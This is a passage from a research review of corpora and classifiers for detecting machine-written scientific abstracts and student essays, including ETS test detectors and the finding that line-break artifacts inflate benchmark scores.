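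Mosca and colleagues trained their classifiers without any GPT-3 papers and kept 1,000 of them for a separate test. Their fine-tuned GPT-3 detector labelled 99.96% of the ordinary test papers correctly but caught only 25.9% of the GPT-3 papers. After they added GPT-3 papers to the training data, the Galactica-based classifier caught 70% of the GPT-3 test papers, up from 24.6%. A RoBERTa classifier caught all of them but also flagged 64% of the human papers in another test set as machine-generated.

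Abdalla, Malberg and colleagues (2023) extended this corpus in *A Benchmark Dataset to Distinguish Human-Written and Machine-Generated Scientific Papers*. They excluded human papers from after November 2022 and added papers in which ChatGPT had paraphrased some of the sections. Two simple classifiers that used only word frequencies scored above 90% on the ordinary test but dropped sharply on the GPT-3 papers. On the partly paraphrased papers, only RoBERTa did reasonably well, catching 75%. Abdalla and colleagues attributed this partly to its tendency to flag text too readily, which doesn't lower its score on a test set with no fully human papers.

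Competitors in DAGPap24, the 2024 successor to DAGPap22, had to label every word of an article as human or machine, rather than classify the whole text. Chamezopoulos and colleagues altered about a quarter of each article in their corpus, in passages of 2,500 to 4,000 characters, or roughly 400 to 600 words. A small T5 language model summarised some passages, ChatGPT paraphrased others, and a thesaurus program replaced about three-quarters of the eligible words in the rest. The organisers' baseline, a version of the BERT transformer trained on scientific papers, reached a macro-F1 of 87%. Of the 28 teams, the top four scored above 99%. Another team scored 89.8% in the competition and 99.5% later, after fixing a fault in how its program split text into tokens.

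The organisers took the high scores as evidence of how hard it is to build a realistic corpus, not as a sign that the problem was solved, because the competitors had trained on the same three kinds of alteration that appeared in the test. Long blocks of machine text are also easier to find than the frequent switches in the documents that Dycke and colleagues logged.

Zhang, Ge and Liu, in *Nuanced Multi-class Detection of Machine-Generated Scientific Text*, also used more than two labels. Their corpus has about 50,000 abstracts, mostly from medicine, computer science, physics, engineering and biology. ChatGPT produced the machine-generated ones by paraphrasing human abstracts, summarising a paper's introduction, or writing from a title alone. Classifiers had to label each abstract as human, paraphrased, summarised or generated. The best classifier was right 97.6% of the time, and it separated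 human from machine text more reliably than it separated the three kinds of machine text.

### The corpora of 2025

Most of the machine text described so far came from models that were out of date by 2025. *Detection of AI-generated Content in Scientific Abstracts* (Estevanell-Valladares, Picazo-Izquierdo and Mitkov, 2025) uses GPT-4.1, a far more capable model. The paper pairs human abstracts from before 2021, in 12 fields from physics to sociology, with abstracts that GPT-4.1 wrote from the first ten pages of the same papers. The human abstracts contain about 157,000 words, which suggests roughly 800 to 1,000 pairs. The two abstracts in each pair were kept together in either the training or the test data, so no classifier was tested on an abstract whose counterpart it had seen in training.

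Eight chatbots first labelled each abstract "human" or "machine" without seeing any examples. The best ones had an accuracy of about 49%, and the highest F1 was 0.335. Qwen3-235B, the chatbot with the highest F1, called nearly every abstract human rather than guessing at random. Calling every abstract human would be right half the time and give a macro-F1 of about 0.33. GPT-4.1 did no better, with an accuracy of 48.7%, although it had written all the machine abstracts. These results may be out of date, since the 2026 chatbots that Yuan and colleagues tested did far better on other texts.

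Two small trained classifiers did almost perfectly on the same abstracts. A fine-tuned DistilBERT reached an F1 of 0.974, and a linear classifier that uses only which words appear in a text reached 0.972. The human abstracts contained more words in 11 of the 12 fields and about 14% more overall, although the researchers say the machine abstracts were longer and suggest that this may have helped the classifiers. Length may still have been a clue, but stock openings such as "This paper presents", which the researchers also mention, are a more likely one. GPT-4.1 wrote every machine text, so the test does not show how these classifiers would do on another model's abstracts.

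*AINL-Eval 2025 Shared Task* (Batura, Bruches and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to identify the author of each Russian abstract, either a human or a particular LLM. The 52,305 texts cover 12 fields and come from human authors and five LLMs: GPT-4 Turbo, Gemma 2, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3 and GigaChat-Lite. Each LLM received a paper's title and keywords and was told not to begin with the Russian for "In this article". Batura and colleagues also rewrote other stock openings. The training texts came only from people, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemma and Llama. The development set, which teams used to tune their systems, added GigaChat, and the final test added DeepSeek and two new fields, economics and biology.

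The winning system, a fine-tuned version of the language model Mistral-7B, scored 91.2% on the development set and 86.4% on the test. The runner-up combined word counts with Binoculars scores and reached 84.6% on the test. A simple baseline, logistic regression on word frequencies, scored about the same on both sets (80.8% and 81.1%). The winner's drop could therefore come from the new model, the new fields, or tuning, since teams could submit as often as they liked during development but only five times on the test.

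Accuracy here counts an abstract credited to the wrong LLM as an error, so the scores understate how well the systems separated human from machine text. But Batura and colleagues left some easy clues in the data. In the training set, human abstracts averaged 126 words while the LLMs' averages ranged from 50 to 86, and people used about ten times as many digits.

Newer corpora cover more models. For example, *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* uses PNAS abstracts rewritten by 23 LLMs. The table below compares the corpora described here. The classifiers were scored with different measures and test sets, so a higher number in one row does not mean a better classifier.

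| Corpus | Human texts | Machine texts | What the generator received | Best result reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 benchmark (Liyanage and colleagues) | 100 papers and 100 abstracts, computer science | 100 GPT-2 papers, 100 partly replaced abstracts | First 50 words, or the surrounding abstract | Accuracy 62.5% (papers), 70.2% (abstracts) |
| DAGPap22 | Abstracts and excerpts | GPT-3, GPT-Neo, summaries, paraphrases | Varied | F1 above 0.99 |
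| COVID-19 abstracts (Theocharopoulos and colleagues) | 14,331 | 14,331 by GPT-3 | Title | Accuracy 98.7% |
| Medical abstracts (Gao and colleagues) | 50 | 50 by ChatGPT | Title and journal | AUC 0.94 (existing detector) |
| CHEAT (Yu and colleagues) | 15,395, computer science | 35,304 by ChatGPT | Title and keywords, or the abstract | AUC 1.00 (generated), 0.997 (polished), 0.88 (mixed) |
| GPABench2 (Liu and colleagues) | 150,000, three areas | About 2.2 million by ChatGPT | Title, half the abstract, or all of it | Accuracy above 99.2% |
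| IDMGSP (Mosca and colleagues) | 16,000 arXiv papers | 13,000 by five generators | Title (except SCIgen) | Accuracy 99.96%, but 25.9% on an unseen generator |
| DAGPap24 (Chamezopoulos and colleagues) | 30,000 articles, about 75% of each unaltered | About 25% of each article | Passages to alter | Macro-F1 above 99%, word by word |
| Four-way corpus (Zhang and colleagues) | Part of about 50,000 abstracts | The rest, by ChatGPT | Abstract, introduction or title | Accuracy 97.6% |
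| GPT-4.1 pairs (Estevanell-Valladares and colleagues) | Abstracts from 12 fields | One GPT-4.1 abstract for each | First ten pages of the paper | F1 0.974 |
| AINL-Eval 2025 (Batura and colleagues) | Part of 52,305 Russian abstracts | The rest, by five LLMs | Title and keywords | Accuracy 86.4% on new fields and a new model |

### How the prompt changes the difficulty

An LLM that receives only a title chooses nearly every word of the abstract, so its style shows throughout. When it polishes a finished abstract, it usually keeps the content, the order and many of the technical terms, so a detector has fewer signs of machine writing to find. CHEAT and GPABench2 show this difference clearly because each contains several kinds of text that the same LLM produced from the same pool of papers.

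Yu and colleagues first ran five existing detectors on CHEAT without any extra training. The best AUC was 0.976 on abstracts generated from a title and keywords, but only 0.644 on polished abstracts and 0.653 on mixed ones. They then trained five transformers on CHEAT, all of which reached an AUC of 1.00 on generated abstracts and at least 0.994 on polished ones. Mixed abstracts remained hard, with a best AUC of 0.878. RoBERTa scored highest of the five on polished abstracts but only 0.529 on mixed ones. Of the other four models, which were trained on the same data, one scored 0.602 on mixed abstracts and the rest at least 0.85, so RoBERTa's low score may come from its training run as much as from the text. The label is also debatable, because a mixed abstract counts as machine-written even though some of its sentences are entirely human.

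GPABench2 shows the same decline for the commercial tools of 2023. Liu and colleagues gave GPTZero 300 abstracts of each kind from each field. In computer science, it caught 30.3% of the abstracts written from a title, 17.0% of the completed ones and 1.7% of the polished ones. In the humanities and social sciences, it caught 72.0%, 43.7% and 20.3% respectively. It correctly identified at least 94% of the human abstracts in every group. These figures are for an early version of GPTZero, whose design has since changed.

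The F1 of the classifier with hand-made features followed the same order, falling from at least 0.96 on abstracts written from a title to about 0.90 on completed ones and below 0.80 on polished ones. CheckGPT's accuracy changed little. With the simplest prompt, it scored 99.96% on written computer science abstracts and 99.28% on polished ones, which on a test set of 20,000 texts means 8 errors and 144 errors.

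The wording of the prompt mattered much less than the task. Liu and colleagues trained CheckGPT on three of their four prompts and tested it on the fourth, and it caught at least 97.7% of the machine abstracts in every field and task. But a classifier trained on one task and tested on another could fail badly. Three classifiers trained on abstracts written from a title had F1 scores between 0.43 and 0.59 on one set of polished abstracts. Those trained on polished abstracts scored at least 0.978 on both written and completed ones. A classifier trained on written abstracts probably learns obvious clues, such as words ChatGPT favours, that are often missing from polished ones. A classifier trained on polished abstracts has to rely on subtler patterns that also appear when ChatGPT writes the whole text.

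Giving an LLM more information does not always make its text harder to detect. GPT-4.1 read ten pages of each paper, far more than a title and keywords, yet small classifiers recognised its abstracts almost every time. The pages supplied facts, but GPT-4.1 still had to choose the wording. Polishing supplies the wording as well, and mixing keeps whole human sentences. This comparison is only suggestive because the corpora differ in other ways too, but it fits the order of difficulty within CHEAT.

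## Which collections of student essays exist, and how well do classifiers trained on them do?

Student essays are harder to collect than abstracts because schools and universities keep students' work private, often with names and marks attached, and the students usually hold the copyright. Most of the collections that researchers use therefore come from test archives, essay websites and data already released for competitions. Classifiers trained on these collections do about as well as those trained on abstracts, and usually label more than 95% of essays correctly when the training data covered the same questions and LLM.

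Copyright also limits what researchers can share. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one that built GPABench2, published the machine essays from *ArguGPT* but only an index of the human ones, so anyone repeating the work has to buy the original collections.

Many essays also come without the question the student was answering, which an LLM needs in order to write a comparable essay. The usual solution is to have an LLM write a question that could have prompted the human essay, then have an LLM answer that question without seeing the essay. The invented question may include details that the real assignment left open, in which case the machine essay follows the human one more closely than a cheating student's essay would.

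### Essays by school pupils

PERSUADE 2.0 is a collection of more than 25,000 argumentative essays written before ChatGPT's release by American pupils in grades 6 to 12, aged roughly 11 to 18. It is one of three sources of human text in *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025), whose corpus contains texts written with varying degrees of AI help. Each PERSUADE essay has a score from 1 to 6, so researchers can choose the level of writing to compare with an LLM's. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) used only essays that scored 5 or 6, on assignments that didn't require a source article, because the collection doesn't include the articles. That left 2,934 essays on seven assignments.

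The pupils' writing level also affects detection results. If many of the human essays contain spelling and grammar mistakes, a classifier can easily recognise those as human, and its average score won't show how well it classifies essays by fluent pupils, which look more like an LLM's.

PERSUADE also supplied the pupils' essays for "LLM - Detect AI Generated Text", a machine-learning competition on the website Kaggle. *Effects of Generation Model on Detecting AI-generated Essays in a Writing Test* (Zu, Fauss and Li, 2025) cites the contest as evidence that fine-tuned language models are good at detecting machine essays. The contest used school assignments, so it is weak evidence about university coursework.

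*OUTFOX* (Koike, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2023) uses essays by pupils in grades 6 to 12 from an earlier Kaggle contest on judging arguments. ChatGPT reconstructed a question for each essay, then ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and FLAN-T5, a smaller open model, each answered all the questions. This gave 15,400 pairs of pupil and machine essays per LLM. Koike and colleagues describe the pupils as native speakers and expected their essays to be harder to tell from an LLM's than those of English learners. However, some of the pupils may be learners too, because PERSUADE, which covers the same grades and probably shares essays with this contest, includes pupils recorded as English learners.

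Their detector is ChatGPT, with no retraining. For each essay, a program finds the most similar questions in the training data. It then gives ChatGPT five pupils' essays and five machine essays that answer those questions, all labelled, and prompts it to label the new essay. On 500 essays of each kind, this caught 94% of ChatGPT's essays and wrongly flagged 1% of the pupils', for an F1 of 0.964. The F1 was 0.968 on GPT-3.5 essays but 0.805 on FLAN-T5 essays, of which it caught 68%. The FLAN-T5 score may be lower because the labelled machine essays always came from ChatGPT.

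Detectors based on word probabilities did badly on the FLAN-T5 essays. The simplest one caught 98% of them but also flagged 98% of the pupils' essays. Its F1 of 0.66 is about what a program would get by flagging everything. Koike and colleagues generated the essays at a high temperature, a setting that makes an LLM choose improbable words more often, and this probably removed much of the predictability that such detectors rely on.

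### Essays from websites

*Ghostbuster* (Verma, Fleisig and colleagues, 2023) uses 1,000 essays from IvyPanda, a website with school and university essays in many subjects. ChatGPT wrote 5,000 essays on questions reconstructed from them, 1,000 from a plain request and 4,000 from four variations, such as asking for the style of a high-school student or for very short sentences. Anthropic's Claude wrote another 1,000, used only for testing. Each request gave the length of the matching human essay, rounded to the nearest 100 words.

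Ghostbuster is a supervised classifier that uses word probabilities. It looks up the probability of every word in an essay under four language models much weaker than ChatGPT, ranging from one that uses only how common each word is to early versions of GPT-3. A program then searches thousands of ways of combining these probabilities and keeps the few that best separate human from machine essays. One feature it kept for student essays compares GPT-3 with a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. Each word counts as 1 if the trigram model gave it the higher probability and 0 otherwise, and the feature is the variance of these numbers. If the trigram model gave the higher probability to 10% of the words, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and at 30% it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A logistic regression then classifies the essay using the chosen features and seven hand-made ones.

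The table shows F1 scores on the student essays. In the last column, the trained classifiers learned only from news articles and short stories.

| Detector | Trained on student essays | Trained on news and stories |
|---|---|---|
| Ghostbuster | 0.995 | 0.977 |
| RoBERTa | 0.974 | 0.714 |
| Perplexity alone | 0.921 | 0.934 |

The RoBERTa classifier did nearly as well as Ghostbuster on familiar types of writing, but its performance fell far more on unfamiliar ones. This supports Hao's view that detectors built on broad features generalize better than those that learn from the raw text. The small gap in the first column is weak evidence, however, because a few errors could account for it. Verma and colleagues split 1,000 human and 1,000 ChatGPT essays into training, tuning and test sets, so the test set had at most a few hundred essays.

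A perplexity threshold alone also did well on these essays, though it did poorly on formal research prose. It failed on short stories, where a threshold learned from the other two kinds of text scored only 0.49. Six students with experience using text generators each judged 50 documents from the three collections, and their average accuracy was 59%.

*DACTYL* uses a larger sample from the same website, 100,000 IvyPanda essays. To keep the machine essays from being too good, it prompted each LLM to write as a pupil in grades 9 to 12 or as an undergraduate, and to copy the style of a random human essay included in the prompt. For ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners, it gave the LLM the original question and a grade level and prompted it to write as a learner. Someone trying to avoid suspicion might well give similar instructions, so these machine essays are more realistic than answers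 to a bare question.

### Learners of English and test candidates

Chinese university students wrote 1,845 of the human essays in *ArguGPT*, either in class or as homework. Candidates for the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, wrote 1,680. The other 590 are model answers for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Liu and colleagues took these from 14 preparation books because they knew of no public collection of real GRE essays. The GRE essays are therefore polished, and only six received a low score from an automatic marking system.

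Seven OpenAI models, from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 Turbo, answered the same questions. Liu and colleagues tried several wordings of the request and chose the one whose essays got the best marks. They discarded about half of the 9,647 essays because they were too short, repeated themselves or overlapped with another essay. GPT-2 did worst, with only 563 usable essays out of 4,573. They also corrected spacing, capital letters and apostrophes in the human and machine texts, and deleted sentences that began "As an AI model", so that a classifier could not rely on these clues.

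A fine-tuned RoBERTa correctly classified 99.4% of 700 held-out essays. A support vector machine reached 95% accuracy using only the frequencies of 467 words, mostly grammatical ones such as "the" and "of", and 80% using only 14 punctuation marks. The phrase "can help to" appeared 373 times in the machine essays and 8 times in the human ones, while "so I think" appeared twice in the machine essays and 126 times in the human ones. Differences like these arise partly because most of the student writers were learning English, so they might not help classify essays by fluent students.

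RoBERTa also correctly labelled 98.5% of 500 essays by other Chinese learners, who ranged from high-school pupils to final-year English majors. The essay topics were probably not in the training data.

ChatGPT did no better than guessing at classifying the *ArguGPT* essays. Without any examples, it called nearly all of them machine-written, and one or two labelled pairs did not help. Koike and colleagues got far better results with a version of the same model, but they gave it ten examples chosen to match the question.

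Liu and colleagues also tested 43 English teachers and teaching assistants at Chinese universities, who judged ten TOEFL essays, saw the answers, and judged ten more. Their accuracy rose from 62% to 68%. Over both rounds they recognised 77% of the human essays, often from spelling mistakes or personal stories, but only 52% of the machine ones. They did worst on GPT-2, identifying 37% of its essays, apparently because they expected machines to write well and took its clumsy essays for students' work.

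The Academic Essay Authenticity Challenge of 2025 extended this work to Arabic, with nearly 30 teams taking part in each language. Gharib and Elgendy (2025), in *RA at GenAI Detection Task 2*, report that their fine-tuned transformers scored an F1 of 0.969 on English essays and 0.957 on Arabic ones, above the average team in both. Fine-tuning therefore also seems to work outside English, at least when the test essays resemble the training essays. However, Gharib and Elgendy argue that current benchmarks do not reflect real-world use.

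### ETS's classifiers for its own tests

ETS runs the GRE and other large tests, so it has many essays that candidates wrote under supervision. In *Detection of AI-generated Essays in Writing Assessments*, Yan, Fauss and colleagues (2023) used 4,000 of these essays from an unnamed test, 1,000 for each of four questions, and generated another 1,000 per question with GPT-3. Candidates usually cannot paste text into the test software and would have to retype a generated essay, so Yan and colleagues added random typing errors to about 2% of the words in the GPT-3 essays. This is roughly the misspelling rate of native speakers who score 3 out of 6 on a GRE essay.

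Yan and colleagues built two detectors. One is a support vector machine that uses nearly 200 measurements from e-rater, the program that ETS uses to score essays automatically, and it was about 96% accurate. The three most useful measurements alone gave 90%, and using more than about 15 barely improved accuracy. The researchers did not name these measurements, in case candidates used the information to avoid detection. They did report that, in a small sample, GPT-3's essays had no grammatical errors, while even the best human essay had some. The added typing errors made this difference much smaller in the full set, but other differences remained.

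The other detector, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, correctly classified 99.75% of 1,600 test essays, mislabelling two human and two machine essays. Yan and colleagues point out that an essay full of language errors is almost certainly human, but a fluent, well-organised one may be either. They also found that e-rater gave the top score to more than 20% of the GPT-3 essays and only 2.5% of the human ones, which creates a strong motive for cheating.

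The training and test essays answered the same four questions, so this result does not show how well the detectors would work on a new question. A later ETS study used 50 GRE questions. According to Zu and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues (2024) took 10,000 human and 10,000 ChatGPT essays on these questions and reached nearly 100% accuracy with e-rater measurements and perplexity. They also tested for bias against non-native writers and found none.

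Zu and colleagues used 5,745 essays on 20 questions from an English proficiency test. Candidates, mostly young adults, had ten minutes to write at least 100 words. They all wrote at test centres the first time ETS used the question, so they are unlikely to have prepared an answer in advance. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote 6,000 essays. Each question had 15 versions of the instructions, with different target lengths and opinions to defend, which makes the machine essays more varied than those from a single request.

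After training on both LLMs' essays, RoBERTa wrongly flagged 9 of 1,000 human essays and missed 1 of 2,000 machine essays, while the support vector machine wrongly flagged 41 and missed 55. Zu and colleagues then trained one RoBERTa detector on each LLM and averaged the two probabilities. If one detector gives an essay a 95% chance of being machine-written and the other gives it 2%, the average is 48.5%, just below the 50% needed for a flag. A human essay that misleads only one detector is therefore often not flagged. With averaging, 1 human essay was wrongly flagged and 14 machine essays were missed. Counts this small could easily change with a different 1,000 candidates, but such averaging should reduce false flags and increase misses.

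The table compares the collections for which researchers report sizes and scores. The studies used different measures and test essays, so their scores cannot be used to rank the detectors.

| Collection | Human writers | Human essays | Machine essays | Best result reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OUTFOX (Koike and colleagues) | American school pupils | 15,400 | 15,400 by each of three LLMs | F1 0.97 |
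| Ghostbuster essays (Verma and colleagues) | School and university students | 1,000 | 5,000 by ChatGPT, 1,000 by Claude | F1 0.995 |
| ArguGPT (Liu and colleagues) | Chinese university students, TOEFL candidates, authors of GRE model answers | 4,115 | 4,038 by seven OpenAI models | Accuracy 99.4% |
| Unnamed ETS test (Yan and colleagues) | Test candidates | 4,000 | 4,000 by GPT-3 | Accuracy 99.75% |
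| English proficiency test (Zu and colleagues) | Test candidates, mostly young adults | 5,745 | 12,000 by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 1 in 1,000 human essays flagged, 14 in 2,000 machine essays missed |

### Matching an essay against a pool of machine answers

A testing organisation that knows its questions in advance can use a method closer to a plagiarism check. Hao describes GPTCollider, an ETS detector that works this way. ETS has LLMs write a large pool of answers to each question, for example 200, and the program compares each submitted essay with all of them. Substantial overlap with one answer suggests that the candidate used an LLM. This can work even if the candidate rewrote part of the answer, because the untouched passages may still match. Classifiers that judge the whole essay struggle with such mixed text.

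The method depends on LLMs giving similar answers to the same question. Yan and colleagues measured this similarity by counting the three-word sequences that pairs of essays shared. On the simplest version of their scale, two essays that each contain 300 distinct sequences and share 30 of them have a similarity of 30/300 = 0.1. Only about one in a thousand pairs of GPT-3 essays exceeded 0.1. If that rate held independently for every comparison, a new GPT-3 essay would have only about an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of exceeding 0.1 with at least one essay in a pool of 200.

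Human essays on the same question were almost as similar to each other, perhaps partly because writers repeat the question's wording. A practical system therefore needs a finer comparison. Yan and colleagues report that classifiers combining several similarity measures do significantly better. Zu and colleagues found that GPT-4's essays varied more than GPT-3.5's, though less than people's, so a pool may need more essays to cover a newer model. Hao calls GPTCollider's results in practice promising but gives no error rates. The method suits only tests with a few fixed questions, because nobody can prepare 200 answers to every essay topic a university might set.

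### Why a supervised test is easier than coursework

When the question is fixed, the human and machine essays share a topic and are roughly the same length, so a classifier can be trained on differences in the writing itself. ETS also has thousands of essays written under supervision, so it can measure how often a detector wrongly flags candidates who answered the same question. *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (2024), which also tests detectors across LLMs, notes that accuracy depends on the context and on the texts used for comparison. ETS's high detection scores therefore apply to its own tests and would probably be lower elsewhere.

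Coursework has few of these advantages. Lecturers set new topics each year, essays can run to thousands of words and quote sources, and students may revise them for weeks. ETS notes that test organisers can restrict access to AI tools during a proctored test, but that AI use in unsupervised assignments is hard to control. Yan and colleagues also simulated a simple form of cheating, in which the candidate retypes one complete answer with a few mistakes. They expect real users to revise more, and think enough edits could remove the differences between human and machine essays.

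Test software can also record how a candidate writes. According to Hao, people composing an essay pause, type in bursts and go back to revise, while people copying a finished text do this much less. Someone reading a finished coursework file can't see these patterns.

None of the collections described here contains coursework with a verified record of how each student used AI. BAWE, another source of human text for *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education*, holds 2,761 real assignments from three British universities in 35 disciplines, but all predate 2004. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) studied students' own assignments, but had to compare them with LLM text based on published journal articles instead of LLM answers to the same assignments. The texts that Dycke and colleagues logged have such a record, but people wrote them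 for the study, not for a course.

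## Why do near-perfect benchmark scores mislead?

Most of the high scores on abstracts and essays come from training a classifier on one part of a collection and testing it on the other. Both parts went through the same downloading, cleaning and generation, so any difference this process introduced between the human and machine texts appears in both. A classifier can score almost perfectly by learning to spot that difference, and then fail on texts from anywhere else.

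Voznyuk and Grabovoy looked for such flaws in ten sets of English scientific texts. Four come from GPABench2, CHEAT and IDMGSP. The other six contain arXiv abstracts or peer reviews and belong to a family of corpora that began with *M4* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2023). The organisers of the SemEval-2024 and COLING-2025 competitions built on M4's data and added text from newer LLMs, so a flaw in M4's human texts could pass to the later corpora.

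### A classifier that ignores the words

Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained their surface classifier, which uses 27 features but no words, on up to 10,000 human and 10,000 machine texts from each dataset. Its macro-F1 was at least 0.951 on all three sets of arXiv abstracts. On the same sets, Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars and a DeBERTa transformer fine-tuned on each set scored no higher than 0.868.

DeBERTa was a weak baseline, however. It scored 0.781 on GPABench2's computer science abstracts, where a simple word-frequency classifier reached 0.999. Voznyuk and Grabovoy also compare their surface classifier with the competition winners, but the comparison is not like-for-like. The COLING-2025 winner, described in *Advacheck at GenAI Detection Task 1* (Gritsai, Voznyuk and colleagues, 2024), scored 0.831 on texts from different sources than its training texts, while the surface classifier was trained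 and tested on parts of the same set.

### Where the line breaks came from

The arXiv help page *Title and Abstract Fields* explains that arXiv wraps abstracts to 80 characters for its email announcements. In M4 and SemEval-2024, the human abstracts have a median line length of 76 characters, so they probably still had this wrapping when researchers collected them. The machine abstracts came directly from the LLMs, mostly as one long block, with a median line length of about 480 characters. The released datasets kept this difference in layout.

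| arXiv abstracts in | Human texts with a double space | Machine texts with a double space | Human texts with a line break | Machine texts with a line break | Surface classifier's macro-F1, original layout | Same, after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | 100% | 2.2% | 100% | 53.1% | 0.995 | 0.746 |
| SemEval-2024 | 100% | 2.0% | 100% | 66.3% | 0.997 | 0.729 |
| COLING-2025 | 4.3% | 6.8% | 90.6% | 26.3% | 0.951 | 0.752 |

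A program that labels a SemEval-2024 abstract human if it contains a double space, and machine-generated otherwise, is right 99% of the time. The COLING-2025 abstracts no longer have this difference, but the difference in line breaks remains.

The last column gives the scores after Voznyuk and Grabovoy normalised the layout. They replaced every line break and run of spaces with a single space, and made quotation marks and dashes uniform. The surface classifier's scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27. A word-frequency classifier, which ignores layout, scored between 0.88 and 0.92 on these abstracts. Human and machine abstracts therefore differ in wording, but less sharply than the near-perfect scores suggest.

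Wang and colleagues warned that "multiple newlines and bullet points" in machine text could help detectors, but in their arXiv abstracts the stronger clue was in the human text. Voznyuk and Grabovoy report that Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) also noticed numbered lists and regular line breaks in the machine text in *RAID* and estimated that they had little effect on detection. That may be true for RAID, a benchmark covering eight types of text, but not for arXiv abstracts.

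Duplicate human abstracts in M4, another suspected flaw, had little effect on scores. M4 stores each human arXiv abstract about five times, once for each LLM, so copies of the same abstract can end up in both the training and the test data. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy kept all copies of each abstract in the same split, the average macro-F1 changed by only about 0.005.

### Changing the layout without changing a word

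A flaw in a corpus does not prove that detectors already in use are sensitive to it. Voznyuk and Grabovoy tested this on 500 machine texts from each set:

1. They normalised the layout of each text.
2. They gave it the layout of the human texts in the same set, with lines of similar length and double spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes at the same rates.
3. They checked that the letters and digits were unchanged and in the same order.
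4. As a placebo, they repeated the process with the layout of the machine texts.
5. Among the texts that a detector had originally caught, they counted how many it now labelled human, and subtracted the share that the placebo also reversed.

The placebo is needed because a detector may change its verdict after any edit, even one that doesn't make the text more like the human examples. The table shows results for three public detectors, none trained on these corpora. The HC3 detector is a RoBERTa classifier released with a collection of human and ChatGPT answers to questions.

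| Detector | Machine abstracts caught before the edit | Correct verdicts reversed, M4 | SemEval-2024 | COLING-2025 | Average fall in score, all 500 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 detector | 32–44% | 58% | 45% | 42% | 0.20 to 0.27 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 38–51% | 23% | 34% | 35% | 0.12 to 0.14 |
| RADAR | 23–33% | 5% | 18% | 12% | −0.02 to 0.01 |

On M4, for example, the HC3 detector caught 183 of the 500 machine abstracts, and the human layout reversed about 106 more of those verdicts than the placebo did. The paper's summary gives 20–27% as the share of a detector's correct decisions that re-wrapping reverses, but in the detailed results that range is the average fall in the HC3 detector's score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

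The reversed shares cover only the few texts that a detector had caught, and those may have been unusually sensitive to layout. The average fall in score is the safer measure because it covers all 500 texts. By that measure, RADAR is insensitive to line breaks, although it caught the fewest arXiv abstracts in the first place.

IDMGSP makes it possible to test whether the HC3 detector treats line breaks as a sign of human writing, because 24% of the machine-written introductions there contain line breaks and none of the human ones do. If the detector does, the machine layout should fool it more often than the human layout. The machine layout reversed 42% of the correct verdicts, compared with 8% for the human layout. On CHEAT, where human and machine text have the same layout, the edit made almost no difference.

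Giving correctly classified human texts the machine layout, by contrast, changed at most 2% of the verdicts for any of the three detectors. This flaw therefore lets machine text through but rarely leads to a false accusation.

### Training on normalised text

A detector can use line breaks only if its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens for the network, keeps them. RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps line breaks and repeated spaces, while DeBERTa's discards them. RoBERTa scored at least 0.995 when Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained and tested it on each set of arXiv abstracts, matching or beating the surface classifier. DeBERTa scored between 0.69 and 0.77. The gap between the two models' scores mostly reflects which one receives the line breaks.

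They then tested the RoBERTa detectors trained on arXiv abstracts on the four sets from outside the M4 family. Each detector gave every text the same label, for a macro-F1 of 0.333. Training on normalised abstracts raised the average to 0.652. This is a large gain, but the score is still far too low for judging an individual author.

Across all ten training sets, normalising raised RoBERTa's average score on the other sets from 0.662 to 0.692 and lowered its score on the set it was trained on from 0.981 to 0.907. The gap between the two shrank by a third, but about 70% of that came from the lower score on the training set. Normalising therefore makes the benchmark score a more realistic guide to performance on other sets, but improves the detector much less.

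Voznyuk and Grabovoy also found that the surface classifier's score on a set predicted well how much layout affected the HC3 detector there, but did not predict how badly detectors trained on that set would do elsewhere. Ten sets are too few for a precise estimate, but layout is clearly not the only reason detectors fail on new text.

Voznyuk works for Advacheck, an Estonian company that Grabovoy listed as an affiliation in earlier papers. Advacheck sells a plagiarism checker that also looks for AI-written passages, and its *AI Detector Features* page promotes the checker to universities and publishers. Advacheck could benefit if buyers lose trust in free detectors, and the study did not test the company's own detector. However, the study also casts doubt on data from a competition that Advacheck won, and anyone with the files can count the double spaces.

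### Differences in style that normalising does not remove

In CHEAT and GPABench2, the human and machine abstracts have nearly the same layout. The four formatting features alone reach an AUC of 0.52 to 0.55, barely better than guessing, and normalising changes the surface classifier's score by at most 0.002. The surface classifier still scores 0.83 on CHEAT and about 0.94 on GPABench2, mainly because of average word length, and the word-frequency classifier scores at least 0.99 on both.

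These scores reflect how ChatGPT wrote abstracts in response to particular prompts, so they are evidence that detection can work. But a difference in style that holds in one setting can mislead a detector in another. *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (2025) examines machine text that imitates a particular person's style. Many detectors that need no training assume that human writing is more varied than machine writing, but these imitations can be more varied than the human originals, which can reverse the detectors' verdicts.

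In *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?*, Gritsai, Voznyuk and colleagues (2024) examined 18 datasets, including the student essays in OUTFOX and Ghostbuster, and concluded that every one failed at least one of their quality tests. In one test, they replaced words with synonyms and measured whether this changed a language model's representation of human and machine texts by different amounts. Such a gap could come from careless generation or from a real difference between human and machine prose, so it is weaker evidence of a flawed dataset than the line breaks.

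### Failure on other kinds of text

Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, trained detectors on arXiv abstracts, news articles, product reviews and answers to questions, along with machine versions by seven LLMs. They removed formatting clues from both the human and machine texts before training. The detectors were almost perfect on the kind of text they had trained on. Those trained on abstracts generalized worst to other kinds of text, with accuracy as low as 57% on news, where guessing gives 50%.

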